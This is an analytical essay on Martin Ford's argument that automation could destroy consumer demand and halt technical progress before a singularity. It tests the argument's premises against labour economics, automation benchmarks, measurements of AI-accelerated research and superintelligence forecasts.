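# Could Automation Stop Short of a Singularity? The Argument from Job Loss and Falling Investment

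## Martin Ford's argument that automation could stop progress before a singularity

The technology paradox is the claim that automation could halt technical progress before a singularity by destroying the demand that funds new technology. The name comes from Martin Ford's *The Lights in the Tunnel* (2009), a self-published book on automation and the economy. Ford, who founded a Silicon Valley software firm, wrote it during the financial crisis of 2008 and 2009. He argues that machines far short of superintelligence will be able to do most routine jobs, and that people without jobs cannot buy much. He concludes that investors will not fund better machines if too few customers remain to buy what those machines make.

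A singularity is a hypothetical period in which technology, driven by machines that improve themselves, advances too fast for people to predict or control. The mathematician I. J. Good described the mechanism usually proposed for it in 1965. Designing machines is itself intellectual work, so a machine that surpassed people at all intellectual work could design a better machine, which could then design a better one. Such a machine is commonly called a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge popularised the term "singularity", and the inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted that one would occur in 2045.

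Ford's objection to the idea of a singularity is economic. He grants that the machines it would require may be possible, but asks who would pay for them. Many other objections are technical. Critics argue that each improvement will be harder than the last, or that physics limits how fast computers can run.

### How wages become demand, and demand becomes investment

A wage is a cost to the firm and income to the worker. Workers spend most of that income on the products of other firms, which use the proceeds to pay their own workers. The marginal propensity to consume is the share of any extra income that a person spends rather than saves. It tends to be higher for people with low incomes than for the rich.

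For example, a company might replace a worker who earned $50,000 a year with a machine that, for simplicity, costs nothing, so the owner keeps the full $50,000. If the worker spent 95 cents of each dollar and the owner spends 50 cents, consumption falls from $47,500 to $25,000, and saving rises by $22,500. That extra saving returns to the economy if someone uses it to buy new equipment, or if a government taxes it and spends it. Otherwise, other firms sell $22,500 less and may cut staff.

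Final demand is spending on goods by their last buyer, plus spending on new productive equipment. It excludes materials used up in making other goods. In a comment on an online forum, Ford gave the example of General Motors, whose steel purchases enter gross domestic product (GDP, the value of everything a country produces in a year) only when somebody buys a car. He put consumer spending at about 70 per cent of GDP. The steel example is correct, but a robot that General Motors buys for its factory is investment, which counts as final demand in the year of purchase.

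In a footnote to the 2009 book, Ford explains why he sets aside investment, even though it is part of GDP. He traces each part of GDP to consumers: businesses invest because they expect people to buy later, exports are consumption in other countries, and governments spend to provide services to people. "It all comes down to individual people buying stuff," he concludes. The breakdown of GDP cannot prove this, since it only records who bought what in a given year. Ford must also assume that firms stop buying equipment once they expect consumers to stop buying products.

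### The lights in the tunnel

The book's title refers to a thought experiment in which about a billion lights drift through a dark tunnel. Each light represents a person with enough money to take part in the world's mass market, and its brightness represents that person's purchasing power. More than five billion other people are too poor to enter. The screens that cover the tunnel walls represent businesses. When a light touches a screen, it dims a little and the screen brightens, and soon afterwards the lights of that firm's employees brighten too.

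Ford then supposes that machines take perhaps 40 or 50 per cent of the jobs of ordinary workers, and that these workers cannot find new ones. At first the firms that automate do well. Their costs fall, their sales hold up, and their owners and top executives grow richer. Once nearly every firm has automated, there are fewer customers. Firms cannot return the machines they have bought, so they cut costs by cutting more jobs, and each round of cuts removes more customers. Eventually the owners lose their wealth as well.

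Ford argues that the rich cannot replace the spending of workers who lose their jobs. He asks the reader to imagine having an hour to sell as many $50 phones as possible, either to Bill Gates and Warren Buffett or to a thousand ordinary people. The thousand are the better customers, because even a billionaire wants only a few phones. The example supports Ford's claim for phones, but it does not show that total spending must fall, since the rich can buy other things. Ford himself concedes that his point does not hold for yachts and Ferraris.

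Ford tests his argument against the slave economy of the American South, which he treats as a primitive form of automation because it produced goods without paying wages. It left most of the population poor, yet it lasted more than two hundred years, whereas the economy in the tunnel keeps declining. Ford attributes the difference to the South's cotton exports, which went to customers elsewhere. The world as a whole has no outside customers. During the Civil War, the Union blockade eventually cut Southern cotton exports by 95 per cent, and by 1865 the Southern economy was in ruins. But the South was also losing a war on its own territory, so the effect of lost customers cannot be separated from the effect of the fighting.

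### The paradox and its five premises

Later in the book Ford lists four things that limit production: labour; energy, land, natural resources and environmental damage; technology; and consumer demand. He then removes the first three in turn. Automation ends the need for labour, clean energy and nanotechnology make resources abundant over decades or centuries, and technology itself becomes almost free. That leaves only consumer demand, which Ford holds a market economy can never remove as a limit, because an economy that produced without regard to paying customers would no longer be a market economy. Unless people receive income from something other than work, he writes, technological advance is likely to be "self-limiting".

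A two-page section in the appendix, "The Technology Paradox", applies this to the singularity. Ford argues that truly intelligent machines, advanced nanotechnology and radical medicine will need trillions of dollars of investment, which investors will provide only if they foresee a strong market for the results. Automating ordinary jobs takes less advanced technology, so it comes first and weakens that market. Ford writes that "technology could essentially kill itself off", and compares the problem to a time traveller who prevents his own parents from meeting.

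The argument has five premises.

1. Sufficiency: AI well short of superintelligence can do most paid work.
2. Order: it does so before a singularity.
3. Wages: the economy does not reabsorb the displaced workers, and total wage income falls.
4. Demand: no other spending replaces theirs.
5. Incentive: without consumer demand, nobody funds more advanced technology.

If all five hold, progress slows sharply or stops.

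Ford's case for sufficiency rests on what he calls narrow AI, software that is highly competent within a limited field. He notes that journalists often compared the general intelligence of the machines of 2009 with that of an insect. He found the comparison falsely reassuring, since no insect can land an airliner or win at chess, and computers could already do both. He argues that most jobs do not use the full breadth of a human mind. His wording in the appendix is a little weaker than the premise as numbered here, since it refers to "a substantial fraction" of routine, average jobs.

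Ford's only reason for expecting routine jobs to be automated before a singularity is that automating them is technically easier. This is plausible, but the paradox also requires enough time between the two events for job losses to reduce spending and for reduced spending to discourage investors. Ford expected machines to approach the necessary level within a decade or two of 2009, between 2019 and 2029. Kurzweil's date for the singularity, 2045, is 16 to 26 years later. A quicker singularity or slower automation would shorten this gap.

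The wage premise contradicts a long historical record, but Ford thinks the record will stop being a guide. In the past, automation made goods cheaper, and consumers spent the savings on other things, some of which came from industries that needed many workers. Ford expects automation to enter those industries too, and new industries to employ few people from the start. At some "tipping point," he argues, businesses that need to expand will mostly buy machines instead of hiring. The lasting joblessness that results is called technological unemployment. Ford thinks economists overlook it because they assume that machines are tools that make workers more productive, and that the average worker can learn to operate them. He questions whether these assumptions hold when machines do the work themselves.

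Ford argues that fear of losing work would reduce demand further. People who see permanent job losses around them would start saving for what amounts to an involuntary early retirement, even while they still have work. In an ordinary recession this worry fades because workers expect firms to hire again. Ford thinks that workers who did not expect this would save the money from a government stimulus. A demand collapse, in which total spending falls and leaves output well below what the economy could produce, could therefore begin long before machines had taken most jobs.

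Ford gives the least support for the incentive premise, treating investors' need for customers as a plain fact about free markets. Yet his list of indicators to watch includes weak consumer spending that pushes investment towards labour-saving technologies such as robotics and AI. If that happens, weak demand speeds up AI development for a while, and the paradox depends on a later stage when even labour-saving machines stop paying for themselves.

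The last three premises lead to three different outcomes, which discussions of automation often confuse. If only the wage premise holds, workers earn less and the labour share (the fraction of a country's income paid to workers) falls, but the economy may still grow. The economist Robin Hanson made roughly this argument against Ford on his blog, Overcoming Bias, where he pointed to people's income from investments. If the demand premise also holds, the economy shrinks. AI progress itself stops only if the incentive premise holds too.

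Ford's argument depends on two conditions. The first is a free market, in which investors pay for technology because they expect to sell something. Ford says that if anything other than consumer demand drove production, the result would be a planned economy, and he gives the example of the Soviet planning agency Gosplan, which failed despite having many clever mathematicians. The argument would not cover a state that built advanced AI for its own purposes. The second condition is that the economic rules stay as they are. Ford wants to change them by using taxes to give people an income no longer tied to a job, and he expects growth to continue if this is done.

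Ford does not call a singularity impossible, but writes that one may first require "a paradigm shift in the way our economy works". He finds a halt in progress "quite easy to imagine", which is a much weaker claim than a forecast. He describes the book's ideas as a hypothesis that still lacks substantial evidence, and guesses that if he is wrong, it is most likely about the timing.

### Marx and earlier fears of too little consumption

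Ford acknowledges that his thesis resembles Karl Marx's. In his summary, Marx predicted that the accumulation of capital would cause mass unemployment and push wages below subsistence, after which consumer demand and profits would fall until capitalism reached a crisis or collapsed. Ford concedes that Marx may have been right about the danger but rejects his remedy of abolishing private property and centrally planning the economy. He compares the market to an engine that Marx wanted to smash and he wants to tune. The technology paradox differs from Marx's argument by adding that the crisis would also cut off the supply of new technology.

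Underconsumption theories, which trace slumps to a shortage of consumer spending, tend to return when machines improve or jobs disappear. In the 1930s many people blamed the Great Depression partly on technological unemployment and the resulting fall in demand. Ford notes that Albert Einstein did so on a visit to the United States in 1933. The economist John Maynard Keynes had written about technological unemployment in 1930, but he was optimistic about the long run and expected great wealth and a working week of perhaps fifteen hours by 2030. In 1964 a group called the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution came much closer to Ford's position. Ford recounts in his second book, *Rise of the Robots* (2015), that its members predicted "cybernation" would allow almost unlimited output with little human help, and that unemployment, inequality and falling demand would follow. They proposed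 a guaranteed minimum income.

The committee's warning did not come true in the years after 1964. According to figures in the introduction to Ford's *Rise of the Robots* (2015), the number of American jobs grew by 27 per cent in the 1970s, a decade with an energy crisis and high inflation. Ford replies to such evidence that something that has not happened yet may still happen, and that aeroplanes also seemed impossible until they flew. The logic is fair, but it means that his case cannot rely on the earlier warnings and has to rest on the claim that AI differs from earlier machines.

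### What Ford has kept since 2009

In the years after his first book, Ford defended the demand premise more often than any other. The economist Paul Krugman had suggested that smart machines might lower wages and produce a society that grew ever richer, with all the gains going to the owners of the robots. Ford (2013), in *Why the Robot Revolution May Turn Out Worse than you Think*, answered that such a society could not keep growing, because the lower wages would leave most consumers without enough income to sustain demand.

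The introduction to the 2015 book repeats this reasoning and adds data. According to Ford, a typical American production worker earned about 13 per cent less in 2013 than in 1973, after inflation, although productivity had risen by 107 per cent. The richest 5 per cent of households accounted for nearly 40 per cent of consumer spending. Ford reads that last figure as a warning that the economy may run out of "viable consumers". It can also support his critics, since it shows how much spending a small group of rich households can supply. A review in the Los Angeles Times, *‘Rise of the Robots’ and the threat of a jobless future* (2015), put the warning more simply, saying that without jobs there will be no consumers with money to buy what the robots make.

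Ford also widened the sufficiency premise in 2015. He now thought "predictable" described the jobs at risk better than "routine", and he included the jobs of highly trained people such as radiologists. He admitted that he had underestimated the pace of change. In 2009 he had written that collision-avoidance systems might "over time" lead to self-driving cars, and within a year Google had shown one in traffic. Faster progress makes the sufficiency premise more plausible, but it makes the order premise less plausible because falling demand has less time to halt progress before more advanced machines arrive.

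Ford asks in that introduction whether accelerating technology could disrupt the economic system so badly that prosperity would require a fundamental restructuring. He does not claim there that technology would halt itself. The book covers consumers and the limits to growth in one chapter and superintelligence and the singularity in another.

In 2025 Ford re-released *The Lights in the Tunnel* for free and wrote that its thought experiment was "completely independent of the details of the technology" and far more relevant than when he devised it. An efficient chatbot from the Chinese company DeepSeek prompted this, and he took it as evidence that powerful AI would become cheap and ubiquitous. Cheap AI would bring job losses sooner, but it is hard to reconcile with the 2009 appendix, where the halt in progress depends on advanced technology costing trillions.

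A new edition of *Rise of the Robots* followed in June 2026. Ford (2026), in *A new edition of “Rise of the Robots” will be available*, described it as extensively updated for generative AI and robotics, with attention to the future economy and job market. Oneworld, which published the British edition (Ford, 2026), warned of mass unemployment and "the implosion of the capitalist economy as we know it". Ford used neither his announcement nor his 2015 introduction to withdraw or repeat the claim that technology could stop itself. His 2009 appendix remains the place where he argues for it under that name.

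## Whether AI short of superintelligence can run the economy, and whether it comes first

Ford's first two premises, sufficiency and order, are about what machines can do and when, rather than spending. One can be true and the other false, and the same evidence can support one while weakening the other. An AI that learns office work quickly supports sufficiency, but if it learns AI research just as quickly, it undermines order.

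### Jobs as bundles of tasks

Economists who study automation often treat a job as a bundle of tasks, some easier to automate than others. A radiologist reads scans, but also discusses cases with other doctors and takes responsibility for the diagnosis. The job disappears only when machines can do every task, or when the employer finds someone else to do the tasks they can't.

Ford reasoned similarly in 2009, when he compared a radiologist with a housekeeper. The radiologist trains for at least thirteen years after high school and the housekeeper needs no formal education, yet he expected the radiologist's work to be easier to automate. A medical scan has a known scale and orientation, and the task may simply be to find something unusual, such as a tumour. To tidy a living room, a robot must recognise hundreds of objects in any position and know where each one belongs. Ford called radiology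 a "software" job because a program alone could replace the person. Such jobs also tend to pay well, so employers have more to gain from automating them.

Ford used chess to support his view that narrow AI is enough for most jobs. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 by searching through millions of possible moves, and its designers did not need to reproduce the way Kasparov thought. Ford suggested that a program might one day search through legal arguments the same way. The comparison is loose, because a chess program can detect checkmate at once, while a lawyer may wait years to learn whether an argument has worked.

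Ford also wrote that if software can do 20 per cent of a radiologist's work, an employer can "immediately eliminate one out of five radiology jobs". This is right only if the number of scans stays the same. With the software, four radiologists can do what five did before, but if doctors order 25 per cent more scans, all five keep their jobs. Ford noted in the same chapter that American demand for radiologists was still growing because of increased use of scans, though he expected that growth to slow.

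### The tasks that remain

Suppose a project takes a worker 40 hours, or one week, and AI takes over 36 of those hours at no cost. The worker still has to do the other four, so they can now finish ten projects a week instead of one. Faster AI cannot raise that number, because each project still takes four human hours. Tasks that limit output in this way are called bottleneck tasks. If AI takes over a share *a* of the hours, output per worker can rise to at most 1/(1 − *a*) times its old level.

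| Share of hours AI takes over | Highest possible output per worker | Workers needed for today's output, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 times today's | 80 |
| 50% | 2 times | 50 |
| 90% | 10 times | 10 |
| 99% | 100 times | 1 |

At 90 per cent, the table is consistent with two outcomes. In one, output stays the same and 90 of every 100 workers lose their jobs. In the other, all 100 keep their jobs and do the part that AI cannot do, and output rises tenfold. A real economy would probably fall between the two, depending on how much more people buy as prices fall.

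The claim that AI short of superintelligence can run the economy requires only that machines could keep today's economy running with far fewer workers. The fact that the last 10 per cent of each job still needs a person therefore does not refute Ford.

Bottlenecks are a better argument against explosive growth. If automating 90 per cent of tasks raised output tenfold over twenty years, growth would average about 12 per cent a year, which would be extraordinary, but it would then stop. Going from 90 to 99 per cent would raise output tenfold again. Mass unemployment requires less automation than growth that keeps accelerating, which needs machines for practically every task, including physical ones.

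The tenfold figure also assumes that nothing else runs short. A surgeon whom AI frees from paperwork still needs an operating theatre. But an employer can sometimes redesign a job so that the last human task needs no paid worker, as when supermarket customers scan their own goods at a self-checkout. Ford saw firms moving in this direction by breaking jobs into smaller pieces and then automating each piece or sending it abroad.

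### How much paid work AI could do by late 2026

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests whether AI can complete whole pieces of paid office work. The team collected 240 finished projects, mostly from freelancers, in fields such as architecture, game development and data analysis. Each had taken a professional 28.9 hours on average. An AI agent receives the same brief and files as the professional, and human evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the professional's. In October 2025 the best agent passed on 2.5 per cent of projects, or about six of the 230 used for scoring.

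*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) reported a score of 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2, the highest as of November 2026, and about 21 per cent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In thirteen months, AI agents had gone from failing almost every project to matching a paid professional on about two in five.

The score can understate how much work AI can take over, because an unfinished project counts as a failure. An agent that did nine-tenths of every project and left the rest to a freelancer would score zero, yet it might save most of the hours. The score can also overstate it, because Mazeika and colleagues excluded physical work, projects that require interaction with people, and work whose results take time to judge. Their projects also come with a written brief, whereas many permanent jobs involve finding out what needs doing. The 41.3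 per cent therefore applies only to self-contained digital projects, and the share of all paid work could be much lower. It is also a share of projects rather than earnings. The median project cost $200 and the average about $633, so a few expensive projects account for much of the money.

Driverless cars show how bottlenecks work in a physical job. Fortune (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...*, reported that California barred Waymo's cars from freeways on 11 November, after several drove into a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide but kept giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets. In the company's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, its cars had 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Roadworks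 and police cordons take up very little of a driver's time, but a regulator can withhold permission for a whole class of road until a car handles them properly.

Ford anticipated a related obstacle in a footnote. The maker of a fully automatic radiology system would face enormous liability for its errors, whereas thousands of doctors now share that liability. He thought such obstacles would slow automation in some fields without stopping the overall trend.

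By late 2026, the sufficiency premise was plausible for computer work and much weaker for physical work. That is a problem for Ford's estimate of how many jobs are at risk. In a reply to Robin Hanson, Ford wrote that routine jobs were "probably most jobs", partly because two thirds of Americans had no college degree. But many people without degrees work as cleaners, carers or builders. Their work is more like the housekeeper's than the radiologist's, and it can be very hard for a robot even when it is routine for a person.

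### Why the sequence matters

In the same reply, Ford said that "theoretical physicists would still have jobs", while economists who fed data into forecasting models and wrote formulaic reports might have to worry. He expected machines to take routine work first and leave the hardest thinking to people, partly because of where investment was going. He wrote in the book that narrow AI had practical uses and attracted investment, whereas investors had moved away from "strong AI" (a machine that reasons as well as a person) after the failed predictions of the 1980s.

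By late 2026 AI had done some of the hardest intellectual work, while people still did much of the routine work. In November Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, which had been an open problem in the theory of computation since the late 1970s (Scott Aaronson, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, 2026). On 2 December an Anthropic model settled the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about infinite-dimensional spaces, according to the mathematics blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras (*Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?*, 2026). But the best model failed most of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index.

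These results count against Ford's reason for expecting routine work to be automated first, though they come from mathematics rather than theoretical physics. Computers can check a proof line by line, which gives a machine a clear signal of success. It is much harder to check automatically whether a living room is tidy or a client will like a design. How easily a computer can check the result seems to be a better guide to what AI learns first than how routine the work is.

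This doesn't mean that physicists will lose their jobs. An experimental physics student who commented on Ford's post argued that theoretical physicists were safe because governments and curious people pay for their work without expecting a product.

Ford also pictured separate programs for separate jobs, whereas by 2026 the same general-purpose models could write software, complete freelance projects and do mathematics. He did predict that the definition of narrow AI would broaden "quite dramatically". But an AI broad enough to do most office jobs may also be able to help design its successor.

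AI research employs few people. If AI automates it early, few of them lose their jobs and consumer spending hardly changes, but AI improves faster. The technology paradox requires AI to automate other jobs first, long enough before it automates AI research for the job losses to discourage investors.

In the extreme case, AI-driven improvements to AI software could sustain themselves even with a fixed amount of computing hardware. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) cites work on this "software-only intelligence explosion" by Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth (2025). Davidson works at Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI.

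Whether this process would run away depends on how long each improvement takes. Suppose AI researchers first take six months to double the efficiency of AI software. If every further doubling takes 80 per cent as long as the one before, any number of doublings would take less than 6/(1 − 0.8) = 30 months in total, so progress would become explosive within that time, until it met some physical limit. If each doubling instead takes 25 per cent longer than the last, because the easy ideas are gone, progress slows down even though machines do all the research.

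### Evidence from AI research

TasteVal measures part of research taste, the ability to choose worthwhile problems, design good experiments and draw the right conclusions from them. Jaffe and Sherburn created eight research tasks, such as selecting training data for a language model. The model under test decides which experiments to run. A second AI, the same in every run, writes the code and carries out the experiments on a single chip, using up to 40 hours of computing time. The team recruited 24 human experts to attempt the tasks under the same conditions, and took the best attempt by an expert at each task as the standard.

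Claude Opus 5.5 used computing time 2.3 times as efficiently as the best experts, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The leading models' efficiency in using computing time had doubled about every three months since December 2025, after doubling every 14 months before that.

Other results in the same study are less dramatic. The quality of the models' final answers, regardless of computing time, doubled only every 14.6 months and showed no acceleration. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, as often happens in real research, the efficiency of the two models they tested fell by roughly half, though with so few tasks the drop was not statistically significant. They found no component new to the research literature in the 540 model submissions they examined, but the human experts did not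 produce one either.

TasteVal does not test how well AI chooses which problems to work on. AI did worse on a separate test of judgement. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models to choose the better of two AI safety research proposals, and scored them by their agreement with experienced researchers. Claude Fable 5 scored 60 per cent, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for human researchers and 50 per cent for random guessing. However, the proposal researchers prefer may not be the one that would produce the best results.

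The most direct evidence on a whole AI company comes from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small METR team spent 11 weeks reviewing performance data, computing use and staff surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It tentatively guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

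The estimate is uncertain. According to Lorica, it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when the analysis includes other companies' models. Much of the evidence also concerns tasks with clear answers. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the central judgement.

If the figure of two is right, AI must be speeding up the researchers themselves by much more. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) applies bottleneck reasoning to the METR result. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. In her account, AI capabilities depend on training compute and on algorithms that use it better. If both had contributed equally and only algorithmic progress speeds up, its rate must triple for overall progress to double, since 1 + 1 becomes 1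 + 3. After allowing for uncertainty, Cotra's range is roughly two to three times.

Better algorithms in turn require researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes the two matter about equally, so with a fixed amount of computing power, progress rises with the square root of labour. Speeding up algorithmic progress twofold to threefold would then require four to nine times as much labour. She raises this to perhaps ten times, because ideas become harder to find as research advances. Anthropic staff informally reported a figure of about twelve. Cotra calls her estimate very uncertain, and the staff's figure may be off because people sometimes misjudge how much a tool helps them.

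The research bottleneck in this calculation is strong, since ten times the labour yields only twice the progress. It differs from the one in the table because the square-root formula has no ceiling, so adding labour always helps, whereas with the human hours in the earlier example, faster AI eventually stops helping. Research may be more flexible because better judgement can replace some experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore treat research taste as a multiplier on computing time: a researcher who needs half as many hours of experiments gains as much as one whose hardware runs twice as fast.

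### Forecasts that put research first, and the opposing view

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario AI 2027, has changed its predicted dates several times. In December 2025, its *AI Futures Model* (2025) predicted full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's previous model had. In August 2026, before the METR assessment, the group reported that its timelines had become only slightly shorter.

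Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November, that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development substantially. They define this roughly as the point when an AI company would rather dismiss all its human researchers and rely on AI than employ the world's best researchers without AI. They also gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Three months earlier, even the most bullish of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, had given only a 50 per cent chance of a superhuman AI researcher arriving before 2029.

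Their methods give different dates for the superhuman researcher. A straight-line extrapolation of recent improvement in research taste gives the second half of 2027. Extrapolating how much faster staff say they work gives mid-2028, and the group's full model, adjusted to fit the METR estimate, gives a median of February 2027. A simple model by Davidson predicts superintelligence in around a year, if a software-only singularity happens at all. These estimates do not independently confirm one another, because several depend on the same short burst of progress at one company. Lifland and colleagues say the METR report was the biggest influence on their change of mind.

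TasteVal also suggests that superintelligence could come sooner. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their doubling time into the AI Futures Project's model, the probability of a runaway driven by research taste alone rose from 51 to 88 per cent, and the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation and not a forecast, because it assumes that taste improves in large-scale research as it does on their small tasks.

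These forecasts count against Ford's order premise even if their dates are several years too early, because they place the automation of AI research before, or close to, the automation of office work in general. They also slightly weaken the sufficiency premise, because Lifland and colleagues describe the AI that could automate all white-collar work as better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, which is not far short of superintelligence. Ford could reply that his argument requires machines to do only most jobs, and that less capable AI might do that earlier.

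Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett of the research group Epoch AI argued instead in 2025 that most of AI's economic value will come from broad automation, not from research. Ordinary work makes up far more of the economy than research does, so even modest automation of it can be worth more than a large gain in research. This argument about value does not by itself settle whether broad automation or superintelligence comes first. But it fits with a slower path for research, in which scientists are still needed for tasks that machines do poorly, and progress depends on chips, factories and power stations that take years to build. If that is right, AI could spread through offices and warehouses well before it could improve itself without help, and Ford's premise about the order of events would hold.

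The disagreement is largely about how far AI can improve through better software alone. The evidence from 2026 does not settle this, because it covers a short period and comes mostly from one company and from tasks that are easy to check. How quickly employers adopt AI also matters. Even if AI became able to do research and other jobs on the same day, research would probably change first, because an AI company can use a new model internally before releasing it, while a hospital or a taxi company may have to wait for regulators and insurers. The speed-up that Anthropic's staff reported came from models used internally before release.

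Suppose AI companies automate their research at the start of 2028, and other employers take until 2033 to replace most of their office workers. If each doubling of software efficiency takes 80 per cent as long as the last, as in the earlier example, the explosive phase arrives by mid-2030, before most of the layoffs. If each doubling takes 25 per cent longer than the last, software becomes about 32 times as efficient by 2033, but progress is slowing. Only in the second case would falling demand have time to affect investment before a singularity.

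## Whether automation lowers total wage income

Job losses can reduce demand in the way Ford describes only if workers as a group end up earning less. Ford knew that most economists disagreed that this would happen, because two centuries of new machinery had left people with plenty of work and much higher pay.

### The Luddite fallacy and the tipping point

Economists call the fear of permanent machine unemployment the Luddite fallacy, after the English textile workers who began smashing machinery in 1811. The usual reply is that if a machine cuts the price of a shirt from $30 to $20, each buyer has $10 left for something else, such as a meal out, and restaurants hire more staff. New technology also creates new kinds of work, such as computer programming. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo call this reinstatement, because the new tasks bring people back into production after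 automation has pushed them out of old tasks.

Alex Imas, an economist at Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the economist David Ricardo at first welcomed the machines of the Industrial Revolution, then decided that they would cause mass unemployment and unrest. Machines did take over the jobs Ricardo was worried about, but goods became cheaper and people spent the savings on services. By Imas's account, the prime-age employment rate in 2026 was the highest ever apart from a peak in 2000. Imas used the example to show how hard such forecasts are, and did not claim that the same thing would happen again. He also said that the telephone operators replaced by automatic exchanges between 1920 and 1940 found other work, but at lower pay.

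Ford accepted this account of the past but expected it to stop holding once the growing industries also needed few workers. He cited company figures from around 2009, in which McDonald's had revenue of $59,000 per employee and Google had $1,081,000. "What happens when McDonalds begins to look more like Google?" he asked. At those rates, $1 billion of consumer spending supports about 17,000 jobs at McDonald's and about 925 at Google. The comparison exaggerates the loss because it leaves out the people who build Google's data centres and those who sell things to its staff and shareholders.

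Ford also argued that the tipping point follows "as a matter of mathematics". If the economy will one day run with almost no workers, then at some point on the way job losses must start to exceed job gains. The inference is correct, but it assumes that automation will eventually become nearly complete and that reinstatement won't keep up with it. It also doesn't establish when the tipping point would come. And total wages don't have to fall when the number of jobs does, since the remaining workers may earn more.

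There is a good argument that reinstatement could fail. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) break jobs down into very small tasks, close to the basic functions of the brain. Seen this way, a new occupation mostly recombines old abilities. Writing prompts for a chatbot was a new job in the 2020s, but it consists of deciding what one wants, writing it down, reading the answer and judging it. A machine with all these abilities can do the new job as soon as it appears.

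### Unemployment, the labour share and total wages

Suppose an economy produces 100 and pays 60 of it in wages. If automation doubles output to 200 while the labour share falls from 60 to 40 per cent, total wages rise from 60 to 80, and capital income triples from 40 to 120. Total wages would fall only if the labour share dropped below 30 per cent.

| Output, compared with 100 today | Total wages fall if the labour share drops below |
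|---|---|
| 110 | 55% |
| 150 | 40% |
| 200 | 30% |
| 1,000 | 6% |

Ford's wage premise therefore requires either a very large fall in the labour share or very little growth.

The unemployment rate also doesn't show whether total wages have fallen. Suppose 100 workers share the original 60, so each earns 0.6. If 30 of them lose their jobs and pay for the other 70 rises to 0.9, total wages rise to 63 despite an unemployment rate of 30 per cent. If all 100 keep their jobs but pay falls to 0.5, total wages fall to 50 with no unemployment.

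Patel raised the low-growth case with Imas and with Philip Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI. Suppose software engineers earn 10 of the 60 paid in wages, and AI can do their work for 9. Employers switch to save 1, and until the engineers find other jobs, output stays at 100 while total wages fall to 50. Trammell thought this was possible but unlikely on a large scale, because AI good enough to replace that many people would probably also make output grow very fast. For total wages to fall in a fast-growing economy, the labour share would have to collapse.

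### Models of full automation

Korinek and Suh's model shows how such a collapse could happen. Machines can do every task below a certain level of complexity, and the level rises over time. People do the rest. The tasks complement one another, so plenty of one cannot easily make up for a shortage of another. With the values Korinek and Suh use, and with the amount of labour set at 1, output is

Y = 0.5 / (*a*²/K + (1 − *a*)²),

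where *a* is the share of tasks that machines can do and K is the amount of capital, which includes computers and robots. The formula applies as long as labour is scarce. Once machines can do so many tasks that labour is no longer scarce, output is 0.5 × (K + 1), and a worker earns exactly what a unit of capital earns, 0.5. The first row below uses the paper's starting values, and the others follow from the formulas.

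| Situation | Tasks machines can do | Capital | Output | Total wages | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 61% | 4.6 | 2.14 | 1.40 | 66% |
| More automation, same capital | 82% | 4.6 | 2.80 | 0.50 | 18% |
| Same automation, six times the capital | 82% | 27.6 | 8.88 | 5.02 | 57% |
| Full automation, six times the capital | 100% | 27.6 | 14.30 | 0.50 | 3% |

Everyone has a job in all four rows. In the second, output rises by 31 per cent but total wages fall by 64 per cent, so wages can collapse in a growing economy even when 18 per cent of tasks still require people. The third row has the same technology but six times as many machines, and wages are 3.6 times their starting level. The extra machines make the automated tasks plentiful, so the tasks that only people can do become scarce and valuable. Korinek and Suh call this a race between automation and capital accumulation.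 The race ends at full automation because no tasks are left that only people can do.

The simulations differ mainly in how quickly automation proceeds and whether it ever finishes. If machines take over 1 per cent of the remaining tasks each year, automation never finishes, output grows by about 2 per cent a year and wages nearly keep pace. If machines can do everything within 20 years, wages rise slightly at first and then collapse before automation is complete, while growth reaches 18 per cent a year. If full automation takes five years, wages collapse after about three. If AI quickly automates a large group of tasks but leaves a long tail of harder ones, wages collapse, then start to recover around the ninth year, once there is enough capital to make labour scarce again.

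These results are sensitive to the assumptions. When Korinek and Suh add an input in fixed supply, such as minerals, that receives 10 per cent of income, wages peak after about ten years even in the slow scenario.

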